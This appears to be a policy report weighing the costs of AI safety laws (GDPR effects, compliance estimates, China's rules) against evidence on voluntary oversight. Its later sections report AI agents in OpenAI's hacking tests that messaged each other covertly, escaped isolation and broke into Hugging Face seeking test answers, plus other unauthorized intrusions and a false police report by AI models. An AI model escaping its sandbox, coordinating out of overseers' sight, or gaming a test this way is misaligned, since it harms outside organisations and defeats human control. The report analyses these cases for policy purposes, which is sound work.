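The most relevant evidence from the technology industry is about Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. It limits how organizations use personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) scanned more than 27,000 popular websites throughout 2018, simulating a user in France, to record which outside suppliers they used for advertising, audience measurement and similar services. One week after the law took effect, sites used 15% fewer suppliers, and they mostly kept the big ones. When a site had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor and dropped one, it kept Google 98.9% of the time.

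Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of the market and adding the squares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The score for these suppliers rose by 17% in the week after the law took effect, from 146 to 171, still far below the 2,500 threshold above which American regulators then considered a market highly concentrated. In advertising it rose by 25%. By the end of 2018 the overall score had returned to its old level, but advertising remained about 6% more concentrated than before the law.

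*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the law took effect to six months after. Google lost business too, but less than its competitors in its most important markets. Its share rose by 1.4 percentage points in analytics, from about 39%, and by 0.4 points in advertising, from about 27%, but fell by about one point in video players. Less popular websites cut their suppliers more than popular ones did, although Johnson and colleagues, who studied only leading sites, found deeper cuts at those with larger audiences.

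Neither study can firmly establish that the law caused these changes. Websites outside Europe with no European users also cut back, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. Regulators did not fine anyone in this part of the industry until the end of 2020, which may explain why some of the effects faded. Neither team could measure whether customers paid more as a result.

Google gained under the GDPR because a website can be liable for what its suppliers do with personal data, so a large, well-known supplier looks like the safer choice. This effect is much weaker under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which put duties on AI developers but not on their customers. Colorado's 2024 law was closer to the GDPR because it also put duties on the employers and lenders that used AI, and those businesses might have preferred a big vendor with a legal department.

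Another finding supports the worry about start-ups more directly. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, from the legal research organization LawAI, cites a working paper which found that the GDPR drove about a third of the available apps out of Google's app store. App developers had to comply themselves, and the GDPR has no revenue threshold like California's to exempt small ones.

### Estimates of compliance costs

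California paid economists to estimate the cost of new rules under its privacy law. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* (Rinehart, 2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, reviews their estimates. After talking to people in the industry, the economists estimated that a business would need 120 hours in the first year to assess the risks of how it uses personal data, at a cost of about $6,800. Changing its systems for automated decisions would take up to 360 hours of programming, or about $33,000. These rules apply to ordinary businesses that handle personal data and don't concern the testing of frontier models.

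The closest official estimate for a frontier safety rule is the Commerce Department's figure for Biden's reporting requirement, which works out at 333 hours a year for each of 15 companies. Business groups including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce said this was far too low. Rinehart tried to check the figure by asking three chatbots to act as compliance officers. Their estimates for the first year were 1,140 hours from Claude, 380 from Grok and 280 from ChatGPT.

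Rinehart concluded that officials tend to underestimate the burden. The chatbots' answers are weak evidence for that, since they differ by a factor of four, one is below the official figure, and nobody has compared them with the hours a real company worked. But official figures are not reliable either. When the Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 federal paperwork estimates in 2018, it found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

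Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, used the same method on the RAISE Act. The chatbots' estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours of compliance work in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. These estimates were for the June 2025 bill, which Rinehart said required regular outside audits. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), is closer to California's law and probably cheaper to follow. At an assumed $200 an hour, even the highest estimate would cost $562,000, only 0.11% of revenue for a company at the final law's $500 million threshold.

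No one seems to have published a measurement of what SB 53 has cost developers since it took effect in January 2026. The law should cost them less than the vetoed SB 1047 would have. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that legislators dropped the requirement for annual independent audits, allowed more time to report incidents, and reduced the information developers must disclose.

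Estimates for Colorado's 2024 law cover jobs and output across the whole state. The Common Sense Institute (2025), a Colorado research group that favors free enterprise, assumed the law would raise production costs by 1% in six industries, including finance and health care. Using a commercial model of the state's economy, it predicted about 40,000 fewer jobs in 2030. The institute called 1% conservative but did not base it on any measurement of what the law would require. The result mainly describes how a 1% increase in costs, whatever the cause, would affect Colorado's economy.

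For technology companies, the institute used a study of European venture capital, which found that the average deal raised 39.6% less money after the GDPR. When the institute assumed a similar fall in Colorado's venture investment, its model predicted 764 fewer jobs in 2030. The institute then cut the whole technology sector's contribution to growth by about 40%, which raised the loss to 30,359 jobs, about forty times as many, and $5.5 billion in output. The report gives no evidence that the rest of the sector would shrink in proportion to venture deals.

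The larger numbers entered the debate. An opinion article, The Colorado Sun's *Colorado's AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), mentioned a possible loss of $5.5 billion and 30,000 jobs, and the state's chamber of commerce republished the article. By then Colorado had replaced the law. The official analysis of the replacement, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189* (2026), predicts a one-time cost of about $56,000 to the state government and does not estimate the cost to businesses.

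The best-known estimate of the cost of complying with the European Union's AI Act comes from a 2021 study for the European Commission, to which the Brussels think tank CEPS contributed. It found that compliance could add up to 17% to the cost of an AI system that the act classifies as high-risk, such as one that screens job applicants. CEPS researchers later explained that this figure was for a company that was not already doing any of the required work. The Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. The study was done before legislators added duties for the most capable general-purpose models, so it does not include the cost of those duties to frontier developers.

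Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) gives the same 17% as an industry estimate of the overhead that compliance adds to AI systems. This may well be the European number without its qualifications. The article also cites a cost of nearly $16,000 a year for each small business in California. Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce uses the same figure and warns that a coffee shop owner might hesitate to use AI. That cost comes from California's privacy and cybersecurity rules. The state's study found that the privacy law covers only 52,326 businesses, so most coffee shops are probably exempt.

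### The same cost for a start-up and a leading company

This table uses invented figures to show how much depends on the threshold. Suppose that a safety rule costs every developer it covers $2 million a year.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Cost if the rule covers everyone | Cost if the rule starts at $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $10 million | 20% of revenue | None |
| Mid-sized developer | $600 million | 0.33% of revenue | 0.33% of revenue |
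| Leading company | $20 billion | 0.01% of revenue | 0.01% of revenue |

Without a threshold, the rule could ruin the start-up. Adding one leaves the mid-sized developer with the heaviest burden, as Trebbi and Zhang's findings would suggest. That developer pays a third of one percent of its revenue, which is 33 times the share the leading company pays but is unlikely to decide whether the developer survives.

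The California and New York laws also apply only to developers that have used a great deal of computing power. *SB 53 FAQs*, written about an earlier draft of the California law, puts the cost of a training run that large in the high tens of millions of dollars, more than a young start-up can usually afford.

A revenue threshold has a different weakness because it can exempt a rich company. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. A company like that could train a dangerous model and still escape most duties under both laws. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* describes proposals to base the threshold instead on a company's total spending on AI research or computing.

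The same paper predicts that AI will make compliance cheaper by running tests, watching for incidents and drafting reports. It suggests that legislatures could pass a rule now that takes effect only when AI can do most of the compliance work at an acceptable price. Automation would help small firms most because they have the fewest specialists. Someone would still have to check the work, though, particularly if a developer used its own model to write that model's safety report.

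### Licensing and liability

Nearly all these estimates are for disclosure, risk assessments and record-keeping. Licensing could cost much more because a developer would have to wait for approval. If a start-up spends $5 million a month and waits six months for a license, it loses $30 million, fifteen times the annual cost in the table. An established company can sell its older models while it waits. AI cannot reduce this cost, since the law sets the waiting time.

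Strict approval and detailed technical standards can be expensive, as nuclear power shows. According to *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, quality requirements account for an estimated 23% of the cost of concrete in nuclear plants and 41% of the cost of steel. These figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in AI, because the product is software and developers already run many of the tests a regulator would want.

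No American developer has gone through a formal licensing system for a frontier model, so nobody has measured what one would cost. The closest cases are the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026. There seems to be no public estimate of how much revenue either company lost or how many customers, if any, moved to Chinese models.

Evidence on liability is also indirect. The Common Sense Institute cites a study of medical implants, which found that liability can make companies avoid riskier products. Legislators may want that effect for frontier AI. It would be a loss only if the abandoned products were worth the risk.

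### The gap with China

The American lead in computing is large. The research group Epoch AI tracks big data centers using satellite images, company disclosures and estimates of chip efficiency. Epoch's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, describes one of China's largest, which Huawei has built in Inner Mongolia for about $6.4 billion. It has the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch expects that to reach 141,000 in early 2028. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that the site has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

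The comparison may even make Huawei look stronger than it is. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have* explains that analysts convert other chips into H100 equivalents by comparing peak speeds, which doesn't account for software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them.

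Estimates of chip production, which cover more than a single data center, also suggest a large US lead. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei. Every advanced AI chip needs this scarce component, and Nvidia gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which implies that it can produce roughly 200 times as much computing power in total. By 2028 Nvidia's memory advantage should shrink to 11 times, but its advantage per gigabyte should grow to nine times, so its total output would still be about 100 times Huawei's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* finds that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's.

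These estimates cover only Huawei's production. China has other chip makers and has imported many Nvidia chips, some illegally. Its companies also rent computing power abroad. ChinaTalk argues that the US government lacks the information to know how China uses its computing power.

The lead in models is much smaller and harder to measure. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. In June 2026, David Sacks estimated the gap at six to nine months. Such figures usually come from comparing scores on public tests, which developers can train for. They also leave out models that American companies have built but not released, so the real gap may be wider. Developers that are behind can stay close with far less computing power because they can read published research and train on a leading model's answers.

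A long delay would matter when the lead is only a few months. But if Chinese developers have stayed this close with so much less computing power, access to more chips might help them catch up.

### The AI rules China imposes

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* takes the worry about competition with China seriously, but observes that China "has hardly taken a laissez-faire attitude" to its AI industry. Supporters of light regulation often assume, by contrast, that Chinese developers are free of the burdens that American ones would face.

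Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to complete a security assessment and register with China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. This works much like a license, because the regulator can keep a chatbot off the market. The services must uphold "core socialist values". Under technical guidance from 2024, developers should build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and check that the model refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images and video.

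These rules are mainly about political control and social stability. They do much less about the dangers that concern American safety advocates, such as models that help people build weapons or that escape human control. The Chinese government published a framework in 2024 that discusses some of those dangers, but it is voluntary.

China's approval process delayed products. Baidu introduced its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until 31 August. Beijing, too, seems to have worried about holding its developers back. Before the 2023 rules took effect, the regulator softened its draft to exempt research and products that companies do not offer to the public.

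China's experience shows that a country can require approval before release and still have developers close to the frontier. The requirement may still have slowed Chinese developers enough to keep them from catching up. They also receive generous state help and face a chip shortage, and no study seems to have separated the effects of those factors from the effect of the rules.

### Testing compared with chips, energy and talent

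The safety duties that American lawmakers have passed are small compared with other influences on the national lead. The highest chatbot estimate for complying with New York's bill is about one and a half full-time jobs, in an industry where a single data center costs billions of dollars. The main federal review is voluntary and lasts at most 30 days.

Decisions about chip exports can matter far more. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The Commerce Department has licensed nearly 580,000 for sale to Chinese companies, though few have reached China so far. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the licensed chips would provide as much capacity as seven data centers like Horinger.

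One of China's strengths is plentiful electricity, which lets Huawei make up for some of the inefficiency of its chips by using more of them. American data centers can wait years for a grid connection, so saving a month on testing would do little for a company that has no power for its next cluster.

The United States also depends on foreign researchers. MacroPolo, a research group that studied China's economy, examined researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers working at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. The $100,000 fee that Trump put on new visas for skilled workers could therefore weaken American AI research more than a reporting requirement would, although nobody has measured the two effects on the same scale.

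A much stricter rule could change this comparison. If every new model had to wait six months for a license, the models American companies sell could lose most or all of the lead that Sacks described. The companies' research lead would shrink less as long as they could keep using new models internally, because developers now rely on their own models to help build the next ones. A rule that also barred internal use before approval would slow them down much more. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a license or bars internal use before approval.

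## Whether voluntary oversight has been enough

Safety rules are worth their cost only if developers would not take the same precautions voluntarily. Some evidence on this came in the summer of 2026, when several companies disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had got out of test environments and into other organizations' computers.

### The case for binding rules

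Supporters of binding rules argue that a developer earns the income from a new model, but most of the damage from a cyberattack or an engineered disease would fall on people who never bought anything from the developer. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, makes this point, arguing that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. A company that weighs only its own losses will spend too little on safety, even if its leaders are honest and well informed.

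Competition makes voluntary oversight less reliable. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, and one waits three months to build better safeguards. If its customers switch to the other developer, it loses money and the public is hardly any safer. Both companies might prefer that everyone waited, but neither can count on the other to wait. A law could make them both wait, though an American law would not bind a Chinese developer.

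Companies can also drop their promises, and they have the most reason to do so when keeping them becomes expensive. Defenders of voluntary oversight reply that developers have their own reasons to be careful, because a public disaster would hurt them badly. That is true of accidents that customers would notice and blame on the company, but less so of risks that are shared across the industry or that outsiders never hear about.

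### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the best-known promise of this kind. It set levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards that each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without this commitment.

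Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- **Unclear thresholds.** The company often could not tell whether a model had passed a danger level. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.
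- **Politics.** Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act too. Instead it found what it called an "anti-regulatory political climate".
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The research organization RAND had described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model as "currently not possible", and thought it would probably take help from the government.

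Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The company cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company now publishes safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances. The public may learn more under the new policy than under the old one, but Anthropic no longer promises to stop.

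The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises worthless. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

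Two of Anthropic's reasons support binding rules, since a law could make rivals pause too and bring government help with security. Unclear thresholds weaken the case for such rules, because if the best-informed company cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, a legislature that wrote the same threshold into law would have the same difficulty. A regulator could still assign the burden of proof, for example by requiring the developer to show that a model is safe when the tests are inconclusive.

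### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, without some of the safeguards its public products have. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to leave each other messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for answers to the test. According to California's complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents.

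OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of when people noticed:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and getting forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | The security team responds to an outage the agents caused, but its leaders do not know how significant the messages are |
| 10–12 July | Agents obtain Hugging Face credentials and break into its systems |
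| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 19–20 July | An alert at OpenAI starts an investigation, which connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full technical report |

OpenAI told the public within about a day of making the connection, but roughly eight weeks after the first warning sign. Accounts differ on how it found out. OpenAI (2026) wrote in July that its own security team had discovered the activity. The complaint says that OpenAI claims to have learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had learned of it.

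The damage was limited. The agents obtained some private data and credentials from Hugging Face, and OpenAI said the events did not affect its customers' data. Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the intrusion themselves. But the agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters on the same day the company's alert went off.

Other cases followed. A lawsuit by four nonprofits, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), lists an attempt by OpenAI's agents to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and their unauthorized access to an Australian government health database. It also lists two incidents involving Anthropic's models, one a false report to the Philadelphia police and the other the bypassing of a paywall around Georgia's vote counts. According to Mascellino, by the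 end of September Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from tests and then entered outside systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident.

OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is hard to interpret because the complaint's opening pages do not define "loss of control", and some of the incidents may have been trivial. For the same reason, outsiders cannot rank developers by how many incidents they disclose. The counts also depend on monitoring, since a company that watches its agents closely will find more incidents to report.

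### Who had to report what

OpenAI apparently had no specific legal duty to tell the public about the Hugging Face attack. KQED reports that no law requires AI developers to disclose such incidents publicly. California requires companies to disclose many data breaches, but that duty falls on the company that was hacked. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

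California's SB 53 requires developers to report some incidents to the state. According to KQED, they must report incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, but not the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running. They must also report when a model deceives them to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless it happens in a test designed to draw out that behavior. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, so the exemption might not apply. Legislators could settle the question by requiring reports whenever a model enters an outside system without permission.

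Even a reported incident might stay secret. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* notes that incident reports are exempt from public records laws, and that the state will publish only a yearly summary without names. This secrecy protects security details and may make companies more candid. But another company with the same weakness would have learned about it sooner from OpenAI's public disclosure in July than from a yearly summary.

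A less noticed part of the law, which comes closer to addressing the problem, requires large developers to regularly send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Developers also may not make materially false statements about such risks, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. An honest assessment written in June might have mentioned the agents' messages and internet access if its writers had known about them, but the OpenAI leaders handling the July outage did not.

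New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force. Its 72-hour deadline would have helped only if the act's definition of an incident covered the attack, and only after OpenAI understood what had happened.

### Whether Biden's reporting duty would have helped

If Biden's reporting requirement had still applied, and the models exceeded its computation threshold, officials might have known that OpenAI was training an unreleased model with strong hacking abilities and testing it with fewer safeguards. They could have asked how OpenAI isolated such tests. But quarterly notices would have been too slow to stop agents that broke in within about a day of finding credentials. Biden's order also gave officials no power to halt a test.

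Biden's order might have made more difference to the dispute over Anthropic's models in June. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* points out that the order required companies to report whether people could trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, the weakness that led to the export controls. One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that a shared system for rating such weaknesses might have avoided those controls. The order did not include one, but government testers might have developed one with two more years of reports.

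OpenAI already had the safeguard that would have been most useful in July. It used AI to monitor the written reasoning of many models in training and most of its internal coding agents, but not the agents in these tests. OpenAI estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. A rule requiring developers to monitor every test of a model with strong hacking abilities could have prevented the attack. Few legislators would have thought to write that rule in 2025, but they could have required developers to apply their own safeguards to internal tests and have an outsider check.

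### What the government could afford to know

CAISI, the federal center that tests AI models, had about $15 million for fiscal year 2026. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest was roughly half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a government technology fund. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the center would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the AI Action Plan.

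IFP reached its estimate by listing the center's tasks, guessing how many people each would take, and adding computing, contracts and support staff. Developing tests and standards was the largest item, at $24.6 million. IFP assumed that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and no computing power. A smaller version of the center, limited to basic tests, would cost $26 million, close to the $27 million Trump requested for 2027. The White House prepared that request before Anthropic announced Mythos.

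The $84 million figure comes from a group that wants a bigger center, and it depends on staffing guesses that outsiders cannot easily check, but other estimates are similar. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-wrote the June draft bill on preemption, thought CAISI needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimated that a larger center would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus setup costs.

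More funding would not solve CAISI's hiring problem. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in January 2026 that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" but that the experts it needs could easily earn more in the private sector (FedScoop). IFP based its budget on a salary of $195,200, near the top of the ordinary federal scale. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute told Axios that less than 1% of AI PhDs go into government.

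Some evidence supports Saif Khan's claim that officials were unprepared because they had dismissed the risks. IFP says that officials hastily formed a task force after the release of Mythos, and that the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to the model weeks later. This lack of access is surprising because the government had received warnings about AI hacking for more than a year.

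But dismissal explains only part of the weakness. Congress sets CAISI's budget, and the center was already small when Biden's appointees ran it. The Trump administration kept its testing agreements and gave it more work in the Action Plan. Officials can more fairly be blamed for making little use of the center they had. Even Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked them to end the pause in its public reports (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

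A better-funded center could have told the Commerce Department in June how serious the weakness in Anthropic's model was. It probably would not have prevented the July break-in, because no law or agreement gave government staff access to OpenAI's internal tests.

### What voluntary measures achieved

Voluntary oversight has produced safety work. CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations even though it could not require companies to submit their models. Anthropic wrote that its original policy had led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It began using those filters in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's, and legislators in California and New York later drew on these policies. If the companies had waited for a law, the states might have had no workable example to copy.

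OpenAI also did more in response to the break-in than any American law required. It paused part of the training of its newest models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August. This is evidence against the claim that cautious companies always lose out to competitors, since OpenAI accepted delays while preparing to sell shares to the public. But it slowed down after an embarrassing public failure, when state officials were already asking questions. A company that had kept a similar incident secret would have felt much less pressure to do so.

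OpenAI also let three outsiders investigate at its offices for six days: two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions. Six days is a short time to investigate an attack that took OpenAI weeks to reconstruct, and the investigators needed OpenAI's invitation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones or at least review the findings.

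The main gap is in oversight of models that companies use only internally. OpenAI never intended to release the research prototype that drove the Hugging Face attack, so the model might never have gone through the government's pre-release review, even though OpenAI took part in the program. The White House accord covers training, but companies signed it only after the attack.

### Lawsuits in place of rules

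States have tried to use general laws to fill the gap left by voluntary oversight. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama followed with a subpoena. Several of the officials involved are Republicans, though their party's leaders in Washington want to limit state power over AI.

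California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that the company broke the state's unfair competition law by misleading people about its safeguards, and that its testing is a public nuisance, which in law means conduct that interferes with the community's health, safety or rights. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. It pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation and its new safeguards.

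The case tests the argument that existing law covers most harm. It has a clear advantage over a voluntary system because a court can compel a company to hand over documents. Bonta says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. If the case reaches the stage where each side must produce evidence, the public may learn far more about the 80 incidents.

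Litigation is weaker as a deterrent. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, 80 of them would cost each defendant $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If the court counted misled customers instead, the total could be much larger. A developer cannot know in advance which method a judge will choose or what precautions would have been enough, but a statute could have specified both.

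A judge who ordered OpenAI to monitor its tests would in effect be writing a safety rule, but for only one company and without a technical staff. The nonprofits try to avoid the one-company limit by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. They ask only for court orders, not damages. No court has ruled in either suit on whether the companies broke the law.

Most other state suits concern what chatbots say to users. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children and other users. Its claims included negligence and strict liability, and strict liability can require a company to pay damages even if it was careful (ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*). Texas sued under its consumer protection laws in October. Courts know how to handle cases like these, which involve identifiable victims and a product on sale,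 but it is harder to sue over a dangerous test that happened to do little damage.

### Public opinion

Americans supported AI safety rules even before these incidents. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. In a Pew Research Center survey published that April, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% worried more that it would go too far.

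Gallup told people that rules might slow AI down but did not mention China, and support might have been lower if it had asked about falling behind a rival. "Rules for AI safety" could also mean anything from publishing a safety plan to getting a license. The answers show that most people would accept some delay for safety, but not how much delay they would accept or which of these rules they would choose.
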